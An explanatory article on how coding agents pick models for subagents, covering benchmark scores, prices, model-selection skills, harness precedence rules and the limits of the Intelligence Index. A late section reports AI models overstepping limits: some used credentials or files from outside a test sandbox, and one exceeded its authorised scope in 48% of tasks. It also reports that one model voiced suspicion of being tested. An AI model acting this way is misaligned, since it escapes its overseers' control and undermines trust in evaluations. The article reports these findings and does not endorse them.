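# Choosing language models by benchmark score and cost, and letting agents choose their own subagents

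## Agents, subagents and who picks the model

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as file access and web search, in a loop to carry out a task. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a login bug, the agent opens the file that handles logins, follows a reference to a second file, changes a few lines, runs the project's tests, reads the results and decides what to do next.

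The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. Some models need more help from their harness than others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even in harnesses that gave them extra tools. Fable 5 finished the game in a minimal harness that showed it only the screen.

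Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session with illustrative figures, a one-line request to fix a login bug takes 45 tokens and the main source file behind the bug takes 2,400. Most of what an agent reads is therefore material the user never typed. All of it has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at one time. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Subagents* that the limit is usually about a million tokens and that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000.

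Developers charge by the token, with one price for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model in late 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku sit below Fable in Anthropic's range. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. At those rates, a job with 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $1.00 on Fable 5.2, 50 cents on Opus 5.5 and 25 cents on Sonnet 5.5, though the three models may well use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

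A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a model can solve difficult programming tasks to the standard of a high-quality production codebase. Anthropic reports scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 45.5% for Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's second version, a 3.6-point gap between two models whose prices differ by a factor of two. The ranking also depends on the type of work. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%.

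### One coding task, step by step

An agent can hand part of its work to another model session. The model that leads the task is the orchestrator, and each session it starts to do part of the task and report back is a subagent. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subagents in its tests, and sometimes more than a thousand. Ordinary use involves far fewer, and one of Willison's sessions shows how delegation works.

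A page on Willison's weblog shows the differences between successive versions of a chapter, with removed lines highlighted in red and added lines in green. He asked Claude Code to use a darker shade for the characters that had changed within each line. Before editing, the orchestrator had to find the code that produced the page, so it delegated the search to Explore, a read-only subagent that comes with Claude Code. In its brief to Explore, the orchestrator asked for the page templates that display the differences, the Python code that computes them, any JavaScript involved, and the style rules for the red and green backgrounds. It also named three directories to check and suggested search terms.

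A few seconds later the subagent returned a written summary. It identified the function that computes the differences, its file and line numbers, and the Python library it uses. With this information, the orchestrator could start making the change.

Willison gives no token counts for this exchange, but Anthropic's simulated session has a similar one, in which the orchestrator asks a subagent how a project handles session timeouts. The orchestrator writes a brief of 120 tokens. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back a summary of 420. The files never enter the orchestrator's context window. It receives the subagent's final text and a short note of the tokens and time used, so it knows only what the summary says about the files. The subagent starts without the conversation so far or the orchestrator's saved notes, so it knows only as much about the user's purpose as the brief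 explains.

That trade is not always worthwhile. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends delegation when a task requires exploring ten or more files or contains at least three independent pieces of work. It advises against delegation for quick fixes, for steps that each need the full output of the one before, and for parallel edits to the same file. OpenAI warns Codex users that a job with subagents uses more tokens than a comparable job with a single agent, because every subagent does its own reading and tool work. Delegation can protect the orchestrator's context window and, when subagents run in parallel, save time, but it generally saves money only if the subagents use a cheaper model.

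### Why the choice became pressing in 2026

Until the middle of 2026, many programmers had little reason to think about which model should do which work. Drew Breunig's *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch* (2026) compares them to programmers under Moore's law, who found careful optimisation hardly worth the trouble because a processor twice as fast was always about eighteen months away. Programmers using language models could likewise expect a better one to arrive soon, at the same price or lower, and make up for most of the faults in a clumsy setup. Fable 5 then came out at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Breunig calls it incredible, but it cost so much, and cheaper models were good enough for so much of the code, that "we started to think about what work went where."

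His main example is GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that came out the same week as Fable 5 and costs roughly a ninth as much. Breunig finds it more than sufficient for most rote coding, especially with good context. He often works out a design in conversation with Fable, then passes a brief to GLM himself.

Breunig reports the objection that falling prices will eventually let everyone go back to sending everything to the largest models. He doubts it, because the same savings will make smaller models cheaper too. Prices since August fit his view so far. Anthropic cut Fable's price by a fifth with version 5.2, but Fable still costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 and four times as much as Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic also recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday coding. Breunig's claim that cheaper models are "good enough" has weaker support, because it is an experienced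 user's judgement and he gives no test results for it.

### Four ways to choose

A person can specify the model in a settings file, or a router can assign one to each request. The orchestrator can also choose, either from its own impressions of the models or after consulting data.

The simplest way to choose a subagent's model is to name it in a settings file. In Claude Code, a short text file defines each custom subagent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* includes a sample file for a code reviewer, with a name, a description of when to use it, a list of permitted tools, instructions and the line "model: sonnet". Codex has similar files, and one of OpenAI's examples puts a reviewer on the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra and a documentation researcher on the lighter GPT-5.6 Luna. Anyone can open such a file and see what its author intended. The drawback is that the same model handles every job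 of that kind, hard or easy, until somebody edits the file. If nobody chooses a model, a custom subagent in either harness normally inherits the model of the session that started it, so routine work delegated from a Fable session is by default billed at Fable's prices.

A router is a component outside the working model that decides which model receives a request. The best-known early case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as one name for several models. Willison (2025) quoted a complaint by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model could change in the middle of a conversation. Routers can also serve purposes other than saving money. Anthropic runs separate AI systems that monitor requests to Fable for signs of misuse. In most Claude applications,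 these systems redirect flagged cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, even though the user chose Fable.

Unlike a router, the orchestrator is already doing the task and has some idea of what each part involves. On 3 July, Willison (2026) tried letting it choose the model. Fable was about to become more expensive for subscribers, and the programmer Jesse Vincent had suggested that Willison tell it to pass smaller tasks to other models of its choice. In one sentence, Willison told Claude Code to "use your judgement to decide an appropriate lower power model" for all coding tasks and run that model in a subagent.

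Claude turned the sentence into a rule and saved it in a memory file for the project. Substantial programming would go to Sonnet, and trivial or mechanical edits to Haiku. Each subagent would get a self-contained brief, and the orchestrator would review the result before committing it to the project. Design, auditing, data synthesis and anything else that relied heavily on judgement would stay in the main model. Claude gave as its reason that implementation work "rarely needs the top-tier model", but cited no benchmark or price. The division may be sensible, and many programmers would probably have made the same one, but it rests on Claude's impression of Sonnet and Haiku at the time. The names "sonnet" and "haiku" refer to model families, and by default Claude Code runs the version that the name currently points to, so a rule written in July can end up applying to a model released in October.

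Willison reported that the arrangement seemed to be working well and that his Fable allowance was shrinking "less quickly than before". He wrote this on the day he gave the instruction and published no measurements. Moving work from Fable to other models should slow the use of the Fable allowance anyway, so the slowdown doesn't show whether the code was as good or how much the subagents used in total.

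An orchestrator can choose a subagent's model only where its harness allows it, and harness makers keep changing the rules. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Subagents* told Codex users that if they didn't name a model, Codex could pick one to balance intelligence, speed and price. In July a user of OpenAI's forum complained, in *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, that subagents now used the parent's model and that they had gone back to copying and pasting between sessions. By September OpenAI was again describing a way to name a model when starting a subagent, which would otherwise use the parent's model.

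The two harnesses also differ when a settings file assigns a subagent to a cheap model and the orchestrator requests an expensive one. Codex follows the file, while Claude Code follows the orchestrator, so the line "model: sonnet" in Claude Code is a default that Claude may override. Claude Code users can also name a model for subagents in a program-wide environment variable. In July, that variable took precedence over everything else, including Claude's choice. By late November, Anthropic had moved it to third place, behind Claude's choice and the settings file, and users who wanted the final say had to turn on a second variable that stops Claude from naming a model.

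Some tools split the decision between a person and the agent. With Docker's *Model Picker Tool*, a person lists the permitted models and describes when to use them, and the agent switches between them during the conversation, judging at each turn how hard the work is.

None of these arrangements gives the orchestrator up-to-date information about the models it is choosing between. Its training data ends before its release, so it may know little about newer models or current prices. It can get this information from a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and data, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Until then, the agent sees only a one-line description, which takes up little of the context window. Anthropic's guide to subagents describes a code review skill that launches a three-part review by subagents when a programmer has changes ready to commit.

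In August 2026 Tim Kellogg released a model-selection skill that directs an orchestrating agent to consult published benchmark scores and prices before it picks a model for a subagent. The orchestrator still makes the decision.

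## How a skill picks a model from benchmark and price data

The orchestrator loads a model-selection skill based on the skill's description. A script then fetches current benchmark and price data or reads a stored copy. The orchestrator filters and ranks the models, and passes a model name to the harness when it starts the subagent. The harness applies its own rules to that name, so the subagent can end up on a model that the skill did not recommend.

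### Loading the skill

An agent sees only a skill's name and short description until it loads the skill, so an unused skill takes up little context and people collect them. Wu (2026), in *The Skills I Built for Weaker Models*, counted 174 custom skills in one setup and had never invoked 124 of them. In a list that long, a model-selection skill's description has to make its purpose clear in a sentence or two.

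The wording of a skill's description affects when the skill runs. The description of *Subagent Model Router*, a skill from June 2026, tells the agent to use it "whenever you are about to launch, spawn, delegate to" a subagent. This suits delegation because it refers to something the orchestrator is about to do. The *which-llm* skill responds to questions from a person, and its developer, ariobarin, gives examples such as "Cheapest model with intelligence > 50?" Nobody asks an orchestrator such a question just before it delegates, so which-llm probably needs a standing instruction to consult it.

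Some descriptions don't say when to use the skill. Tessl's *model-selection* reproduces a skill from bradygaster's squad, a project in which a coordinator runs a team of agents. Its description mentions a "4-layer hierarchy and fallback chains" but not when to use them. Tessl, which both lists and reviews skills, scored the description at 53% and suggested adding a "Use when" clause with phrases people actually say, such as "pick a model".

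A skill can also depend on a user being there to answer questions. *Artificial Analysis Model Comparison* has the agent ask the user what to compare and how to present the results before it fetches anything. Claude Code doesn't give subagents the tool for asking questions, so a subagent using the skill to delegate further could not follow those instructions as written.

According to OpenAI, on most settings Codex starts subagents when the user asks for them or when project or skill instructions call for them.

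### Fetching or reading the data

Most of the data in these skills comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes their scores, prices and speeds. Its Intelligence Index is a composite index, an average of a model's scores on several benchmarks.

Kellogg's skill gets this data from the Artificial Analysis API and saves the results for a day, because the free plan limits the number of requests. *Artificial Analysis Model Comparison*, which uses the same API, puts the free limit at 1,000 requests a day. An orchestrator that started hundreds of subagents and made a separate request for each could use up much of that limit in one job.

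The sample record in *Artificial Analysis Model Comparison* shows the data an agent can use. The model in the record scores 72.6 on the Intelligence Index, 61.8 on a coding index and 98.7 on a maths index. The record also lists its results on ten individual benchmarks, its speed and three prices: $1.75 per million input tokens, $14.00 per million output tokens, and a "blended" price of $4.81, which assumes three input tokens for every output token.

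Kellogg's skill also includes notes on benchmarks, arranged by subject and including their shortcomings. An orchestrator looking for a model to write database queries can use these notes to see which scores are relevant before comparing them. With only a table of scores, it would have to infer this from the benchmarks' names.

The which-llm skill gets its data without an account or a key. One script downloads Artificial Analysis's public list of models, which had more than 520 entries in May 2026, and extracts over 60 fields for each. A second script downloads the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models through one interface, and looks for each model there by name. It finds about 51% of them, and ariobarin explains that OpenRouter doesn't carry most of the rest. For the models it finds, the merged table includes the exact name a program needs to call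 the model, which a leaderboard lacks.

The match between Artificial Analysis entries and OpenRouter names is inexact, though. Artificial Analysis scores a model at a particular effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. One of its entries is "Grok 4.3 (high)", but the OpenRouter name beside it in which-llm is "x-ai/grok-4.3". An agent that passes on only that name leaves out the effort setting used in the test. The match is even less exact for OpenRouter's free listings, which ariobarin warns have tight usage limits and sometimes run at a different numerical precision from the paid version. A free listing may therefore not perform like the model that Artificial Analysis tested.

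### From a table to one model

ariobarin's main example asks for models that accept both text and images, score at least 50 on the Intelligence Index and cost no more than $500. It allows up to five results, and three models qualify.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost of one run of the benchmark suite | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (maximum effort) | 51.5 | $267.82 | |
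| Grok 4.3 (high effort) | 53.2 | $395.17 | about $75 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | $461.59 | about $111 |

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. All three models in the table are on the frontier of this shortlist, because each has a higher score and a higher cost than the one above it. If MiMo had scored 53.0 at the same cost, Grok would have dominated it, and nobody who trusted the figures would have had a reason to choose MiMo. The skill has an option that shows only the frontier, and a script that draws it as a chart.

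The frontier excludes poor-value models but still leaves several. A simple way to choose one is to take the cheapest model above a minimum score. With a minimum of 50, that is DeepSeek. With a minimum of 52, it is Grok, which costs 48% more than DeepSeek, and with 53.5 it is MiMo. At 54, no model under $500 qualifies. A change of a point or two in the minimum changes the choice, and the minimum can't be determined from the leaderboard. The person or the orchestrator has to judge how capable a model the job needs. Whether an index score is a useful guide to that is a separate question.

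The last column of the table can help when the minimum is uncertain. Going from DeepSeek to Grok costs $127.35 more and gains 1.7 points, or about $75 a point. Going on to MiMo costs another $66.42 for 0.6 points, or about $111 a point. An orchestrator with no firm minimum might reasonably stop at DeepSeek or Grok. It should not pick the model with the lowest total cost per point, because that rule would choose a model that scored 10 points for $10 over DeepSeek, which has the lowest figure here at $5.20 a point.

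Each of these dollar figures is the cost of running Artificial Analysis's whole benchmark suite once on the model, not the price of a call. ariobarin describes it as a proxy for relative cost. Unlike a price per token, it accounts for how much a model writes before it answers. By this measure, Grok costs about one and a half times as much as DeepSeek for the same work, provided that the work resembles the benchmarks. For actual prices, ariobarin points users to the separate fields for input and output tokens.

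Those fields need care too, since a model with a low input price may have a high output price. *Subagent Model Router* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at $1.75 for input and $14 for output, and GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8. Codex has the lowest input price in its tier, but it is cheaper than GPT-4.1 only when a job has more than 24 input tokens for every output token. The subagent in Anthropic's simulated session read 6,100 tokens and wrote 420, a ratio of about 15 to 1, so GPT-4.1 would have been about 6% cheaper for that job if both models used the same number of tokens. An agent that chose from this tier by input price alone would have picked Codex, though the skill does tell agents to consider the mix of input and output.

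### Skills with the tiers written in

The skill in squad doesn't use benchmark scores or prices. The coordinator uses the model the user asked for or, failing that, the one specified in the agent's description. If neither names a model, it chooses by type of work, under the rule "cost first, unless code is being written". Code, tests and prompts go to GPT-5.6 Terra. Documentation, planning and logs go to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, and work with images goes to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three. The coordinator may make one adjustment for difficulty, such as moving a security audit up a tier or a typo fix down. The rule that Claude saved for Willison in July is a much smaller instruction of the same sort, which assigns programming to Sonnet and trivial edits to Haiku.

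Writing the tiers into the skill lets a person read the whole policy in a few minutes and predict what it will do. The skill also lists valid model names, so the coordinator starts from models it can call, whereas a leaderboard of 520 models may include models that are unavailable to it.

The fallback rules are harder to defend. If the chosen model is unavailable, the coordinator tries the next one on a list, up to three times. It logs these attempts but tells the user about them only if asked. If every attempt fails, it omits the model name, and the platform uses its default, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Squad puts that model in the standard tier, so a job meant for the cheapest tier can run on a model from a higher one, even though the same skill forbids falling back to a higher tier.

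Such a skill becomes outdated whenever a developer releases a model or changes a price. A copy of squad's skill from November 2026 still listed Opus 5 as the newest Opus, though Anthropic (2026) had added Opus 5.5 to Claude Code on 22 September. The old model still works, so the user gets no sign that a better or cheaper one exists.

Outdated prices in a skill can reverse a ranking. Under *Subagent Model Router*, the agent should prefer the cheapest suitable model within a tier. The skill's table lists Sonnet at $3 for input and $15 for output, making it the most expensive of five standard-tier models on input and joint most expensive on output. By late August, Anthropic's standard price for Sonnet 5 was $2 for input and $10 for output. If the other four prices hadn't changed, Sonnet would have had the second-lowest output price in the tier, but an agent following the table would still have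 ranked it last. The skill's closing checklist includes a step to confirm that the prices match "the current source of truth", but doesn't specify where to find it. Anthropic itself had to correct Sonnet 5's price in August in a skill that it ships with Claude Code.

*Agent Model Selection Skill* falls between the two approaches. It directs the agent to a stored reference file that lists benchmark results, the models available in GitHub Copilot Pro and their relative costs. The agent can compare the figures, but somebody has to keep the file up to date. The skill also applies when an agent's definition is created or changed, so the chosen model stays in the definition until the next edit.

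Skills that fetch their data go out of date more slowly, and for different reasons. An automatic job refreshes which-llm's table every day, and ariobarin says the published copy is rarely more than 24 hours old. But Artificial Analysis can take about a week to list a new model, so the latest releases may be missing. A user who copies the folder by hand, one of the two installation methods ariobarin offers, keeps that day's table until someone runs the refresh command. The script reads a web page designed for people, so a redesign of the page could stop it from working.

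Kellogg's skill uses an interface meant for programs, which should be more stable. *Artificial Analysis Model Comparison* also has the agent reread the interface's documentation before each request as a precaution. The scores in Kellogg's skill are at most about a day old, but a person or an agent wrote the notes on benchmarks, and those will go out of date. For example, a note that a benchmark separates good coding models from weak ones stops being true once most models score near the top.

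### What the harness does with the name

The orchestrator names its chosen model in its request to start a subagent. If instructions elsewhere specify a different model, the harness follows a fixed order of precedence. The table gives the order that Anthropic documented for Claude Code in November 2026 and the one OpenAI documented for Codex in September.

| Priority | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
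| 1 | Model named in the request | Custom agent's settings file |
| 2 | Subagent's settings file | Model named in the request |
| 3 | Environment variable for subagents | Default for subagents in the general settings |
| 4 | Model of the session that starts the subagent | Model of the session that starts the subagent |

In Claude Code, a subagent normally runs on the model a skill recommends if the orchestrator passes the recommendation on. Before 28 August 2026, the environment variable, if set, overrode the recommendation. A switch added on 1 September, which stops Claude from naming a model, restores that behavior. With the switch on, the orchestrator could still load a skill, fetch the data and rank the models, but almost all its subagents would run on the model in the variable.

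An organisation can also restrict its staff to a list of permitted models. If Claude asks for a model that isn't on the list, Claude Code may substitute the newest permitted version from the same family. Otherwise, it tries the model in the environment variable, and then the main session's model. Suppose a session runs on Fable, a skill recommends Haiku to save money, and the organisation permits no version of Haiku. If nobody has set the variable, the subagent runs on Fable. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows a warning with the names of the requested model and its replacement, but only for subagents that the main conversation starts.

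A more basic limit is that Claude can use only four model names when it asks to start a subagent: "sonnet", "opus", "haiku" and "fable". All three models in ariobarin's example come from other developers, so Claude Code could not start any of them as an ordinary subagent this way. Because an orchestrator in Claude Code's standard setup has at most four models to choose from, it would do better to filter a table of 520 models down to those four before ranking them.

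*how i use claude code* also describes skills that send a question to Google's or OpenAI's command-line program and bring the answer back into the conversation. The other model then runs as a command, so Claude Code's order of priority for subagents doesn't apply. Some harnesses accept several developers' models directly. For example, the list in Docker's model picker can include models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

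Even an accepted name may not select the model whose score the skill looked up. When the main session runs on an Opus model, the name "opus" selects that same version. An orchestrator running on Opus 4.7 could read the figures for Opus 5.5, ask for "opus", and get another Opus 4.7. To be sure of getting the newer version, the user must put its full name in a subagent's settings file, and the orchestrator must start that subagent without naming a model.

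The effort setting can also be lost here. Since 3 November, a Claude Code subagent running on a different model from the main session has used its own model's saved or default effort level. Codex also uses the model's default effort if the request names a model but no effort level. A model chosen for its score at maximum effort may therefore run at a lower setting, which costs less and may produce worse work. Both harnesses let the orchestrator specify the effort, though Anthropic describes this for when the user has asked for a particular level. A skill that recommends a model because of its score should give the effort level along with the model's name.

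### Whether Codex lets the orchestrator choose

*Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2* (2026) explains why Codex orchestrators could not name a subagent's model in July. A new version of the subagent system removed the model and effort fields, by default, from the description of the tool that starts subagents. Codex would still have accepted a model name, but the description no longer showed that the orchestrator could give one. When asked to start a subagent on Terra, the orchestrator replied that Codex didn't support choosing a model.

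Codex also gave each new subagent the whole conversation so far unless the orchestrator specified otherwise, and it rejected any change of model for subagents started this way. One user's session on Sol started seven more on Sol, all at high effort, and used 380.9 million tokens. No skill could have prevented this, however good its data, because the orchestrator could not act on its recommendation.

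Users could restore the fields by changing a setting, but that might not work for people who signed in through ChatGPT, because OpenAI's servers could reject the altered tool description. Those users had to rely on a default model for subagents or on separate settings files. In *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, one user restored the old system by editing a local copy of Codex's model catalogue, and warned that the copy would need replacing whenever OpenAI updated the original.

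By September Codex officially supported the choice again, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention the setting that hid the fields. A user with an older version or an unusual configuration should therefore test that the choice works before relying on a skill. If a reviewer's settings file specifies Terra, a skill that recommends Luna for reviews has no effect until somebody edits the file.

Both harnesses let a user see which model a subagent is running on. Claude Code shows it in its task list, along with any effort level set for that subagent, and Codex shows it in its list of threads. Another user in the same forum discussion built this check into the delegation. The orchestrator starts the subagent, reads the model and effort from the running session, and starts again if they are wrong. Under the user's instructions, the orchestrator treats the settings only as "requested" until it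 has checked them.

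## What a published benchmark score says about a task

An orchestrator that follows a model-selection skill assumes that if model A scores higher than model B on a published test, and the job resembles the test, A will do the job better. But A's higher score may not reflect greater ability, or the job may need something the test doesn't measure. The model may also behave differently in a different role or with different settings.

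Suppose a subagent has to read 40 supplier contracts and report the notice period in each, or say that there is none. The orchestrator looks up the candidate models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and picks the cheapest one above a minimum score.

### How the Intelligence Index is built

The index reached version 5.0.1 in November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, it is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the score.

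| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for simulated business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across several business apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes that an open-source project would accept | 132 | 15% |
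| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks from a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete research tasks from a command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve difficult physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

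Each test has its own scoring rule. On GDP.pdf, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion on a checklist. On AA-Briefcase, language models judge the documents, partly by comparing two models' work side by side, and the results produce an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

GDP.pdf is the closest of the nine tests to the contracts job, but it makes up only 5% of the index. A model that improved by ten points on GDP.pdf and nowhere else would gain half a point overall. The tests are also mainly in English, so the index is a poor guide to contracts in Spanish.

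The effort setting greatly affects cost and time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* compares five effort settings of that OpenAI model. At maximum effort, the model scores 57, costs $6.24 per index task and takes about 22 minutes per task. At low effort, a task costs $1.42 and takes under four minutes.

Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not apply to every use, though it considers the index more useful than any other single measure for comparing models. That may well be true, but the index could still leave most of the contracts job unmeasured.

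### When a higher score may not mean a better model

A model may have seen a test's questions or their answers during training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have learned about older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026.

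Artificial Analysis (2026) has taken precautions too. When it launched version 5 of its index in October, tests with private questions or withheld answers made up a majority of it for the first time, at 60%. It removed 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience. On FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution. The other 40% of the index comes from four tests with published question sets, including GDP.pdf.

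A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis dropped MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and replaced the 2024 questions from a US mathematics contest with the 2025 ones. By January 2026 it had dropped the 2025 questions too. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the same reason. CritPt lost 30 of its 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts.

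Saturation can help someone choosing a model. If a job really resembles a test that most models pass, the cheapest of those models will probably be good enough.

Tests become less useful over time, so the index keeps changing, and it has had nine versions in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* shows the model with a score of 61 on 3 September, eighth out of 202. After version 4.2 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it joint first with Claude Fable 5.1 by 9 September. Under version 5 it scores 57. The model was the same throughout, so these changes came from the index.

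A minimum score written into a skill therefore goes out of date. In ariobarin's example, a minimum of 50 allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. When version 5 of the benchmark came out, open-weight models scored at most 46, so the same minimum would have excluded them all.

Small differences in score may be due to chance. A commenter in the forum thread *This is really a great achievement* quotes Artificial Analysis's estimate that the 95% confidence interval for version 4.2 was less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeat runs of certain models. The commenter objects that the firm doesn't show the data behind this estimate. Even if the estimate is right, the 0.6-point difference between MiMo and Grok in ariobarin's example would be too small to rely on.

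That estimate covers only the variation from running a model on the same tasks again. A different set of tasks would also change the score. For a test with n tasks and an average score of p, the standard error from this source is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). That is about 4.3 points for FrontierCode, with 132 tasks and a score near 47%, and about 6 points for Terminal-Bench, with 66 tasks. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode was 3.6 points. Both models ran on the same tasks, so the comparison is more precise than the formula would indicate, but 3.6 points on one test is still a weak reason to pay twice the price.

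### Equal averages, different abilities

Even an accurate average can hide large differences between categories. Raschka (2026) breaks the index down by category. In early November, Mistral Large 4 had an overall score of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Anyone who judged the model by its overall score would have underrated it for knowledge work and overrated it for science.

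Two models can also have the same overall score but differ on the skill a task requires. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same total in September, but on GDP.pdf Astra met every criterion in 33.2% of attempts and Fable in 26.2%. For the contracts job, that difference is a better reason to prefer Astra than the total. For programming, Fable might be the better choice. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, on which Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

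### Guessing when the answer is unknown

If a contract has no notice period, the subagent should report that. A model that tends to give an answer even when there is none may invent a notice period, and the orchestrator can't easily detect the error because it receives only the summary.

AA-Omniscience reports a related measure, the "hallucination rate". A model can fail a question by answering wrongly or by holding back, and the rate is the share of failures that are wrong answers. Suppose two models each fail on 30 questions out of 100. The one with a 50% rate gives 15 wrong answers, while the one with an 11% rate gives about three and mostly admits that it doesn't know.

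The leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort when the model was released in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October it measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which the index lists at high effort.

Carbon and Opus 5.5 are almost level on the index, at 60 and 59. The guessing rate makes up 5% of the index, so a gap of 39 percentage points between them changes the total by only about two points. Without that component, Opus would be level with Carbon or slightly ahead. For the contracts job, the guessing rate could easily be the most important difference between them.

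A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The test also asks for facts from memory, so a model that guesses on it may still report correctly that a clause is missing from a document it has been given. The rate is a reason to check for invented answers, and it should be read together with accuracy.

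### What a model does along the way

Capability tests mostly record whether a model achieved the result. For a subagent with access to files and passwords, how it achieved the result also matters. The index covers this only slightly. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task in which the model broke a rule, but it makes up only 5% of the index, and a low score on it could equally come from unfinished work.

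Anthropic tests whether models stay inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is an isolated environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% figure may therefore understate how often it would do this in ordinary work.

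OpenAI found a similar contrast between models with equal scores. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis scored both it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 on its index. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their given scope. Sol, tested without the safeguards used in production, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. An orchestrator that compared only their index scores would have rated them equal.

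### The same model in a different role

Most benchmarks test a model working alone. In a delegated job, a model's results also depend on its role and the models it works with. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) measured this with nine models on four benchmarks.

One of them was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. A planner received each question and could pass work to a solver, which had search tools. With nine candidates for each role there were 81 pairs, and the researchers ran every pair on 199 questions. These are five of the results, with the cost of the whole run:

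| Planner | Solver | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.27% | $2.64 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | gpt-oss-120b | 71.83% | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.11% | $0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.71% | $2.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.63% | $0.69 |

Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the nine models on its own, scoring 74.75% on GPQA Diamond against 36.87% for Ministral. Yet all nine pairs with Opus as planner scored about 32%. Opus tended to answer from memory instead of delegating, and the logs for seven of those pairs contain no calls to the solver. Ministral delegated the work when it was the planner, and Opus did well as the solver.

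Haiku's results as a solver also depended heavily on which planner it was paired with. It reached 64% with one planner and 27% with another, so no single benchmark score could have predicted both results.

A March post by DAPLab, a Columbia University group behind the same software, reports the same winning pair, at 74.8%. But with Opus in both roles, it reports about 73% for $2.71, while the paper reports 31.71% for $2.02. The higher cost would make sense if Opus had called the solver more often in the post's runs, though the post gives the same explanation as the paper, that Opus bypasses the search tools. With about 200 questions, the winning pair's two-point lead in the post could easily be chance. Both sources found that the strongest model was not needed as planner, but how much harm it did in that role remains very uncertain. A firmer instruction to delegate might also have removed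 much of the problem.

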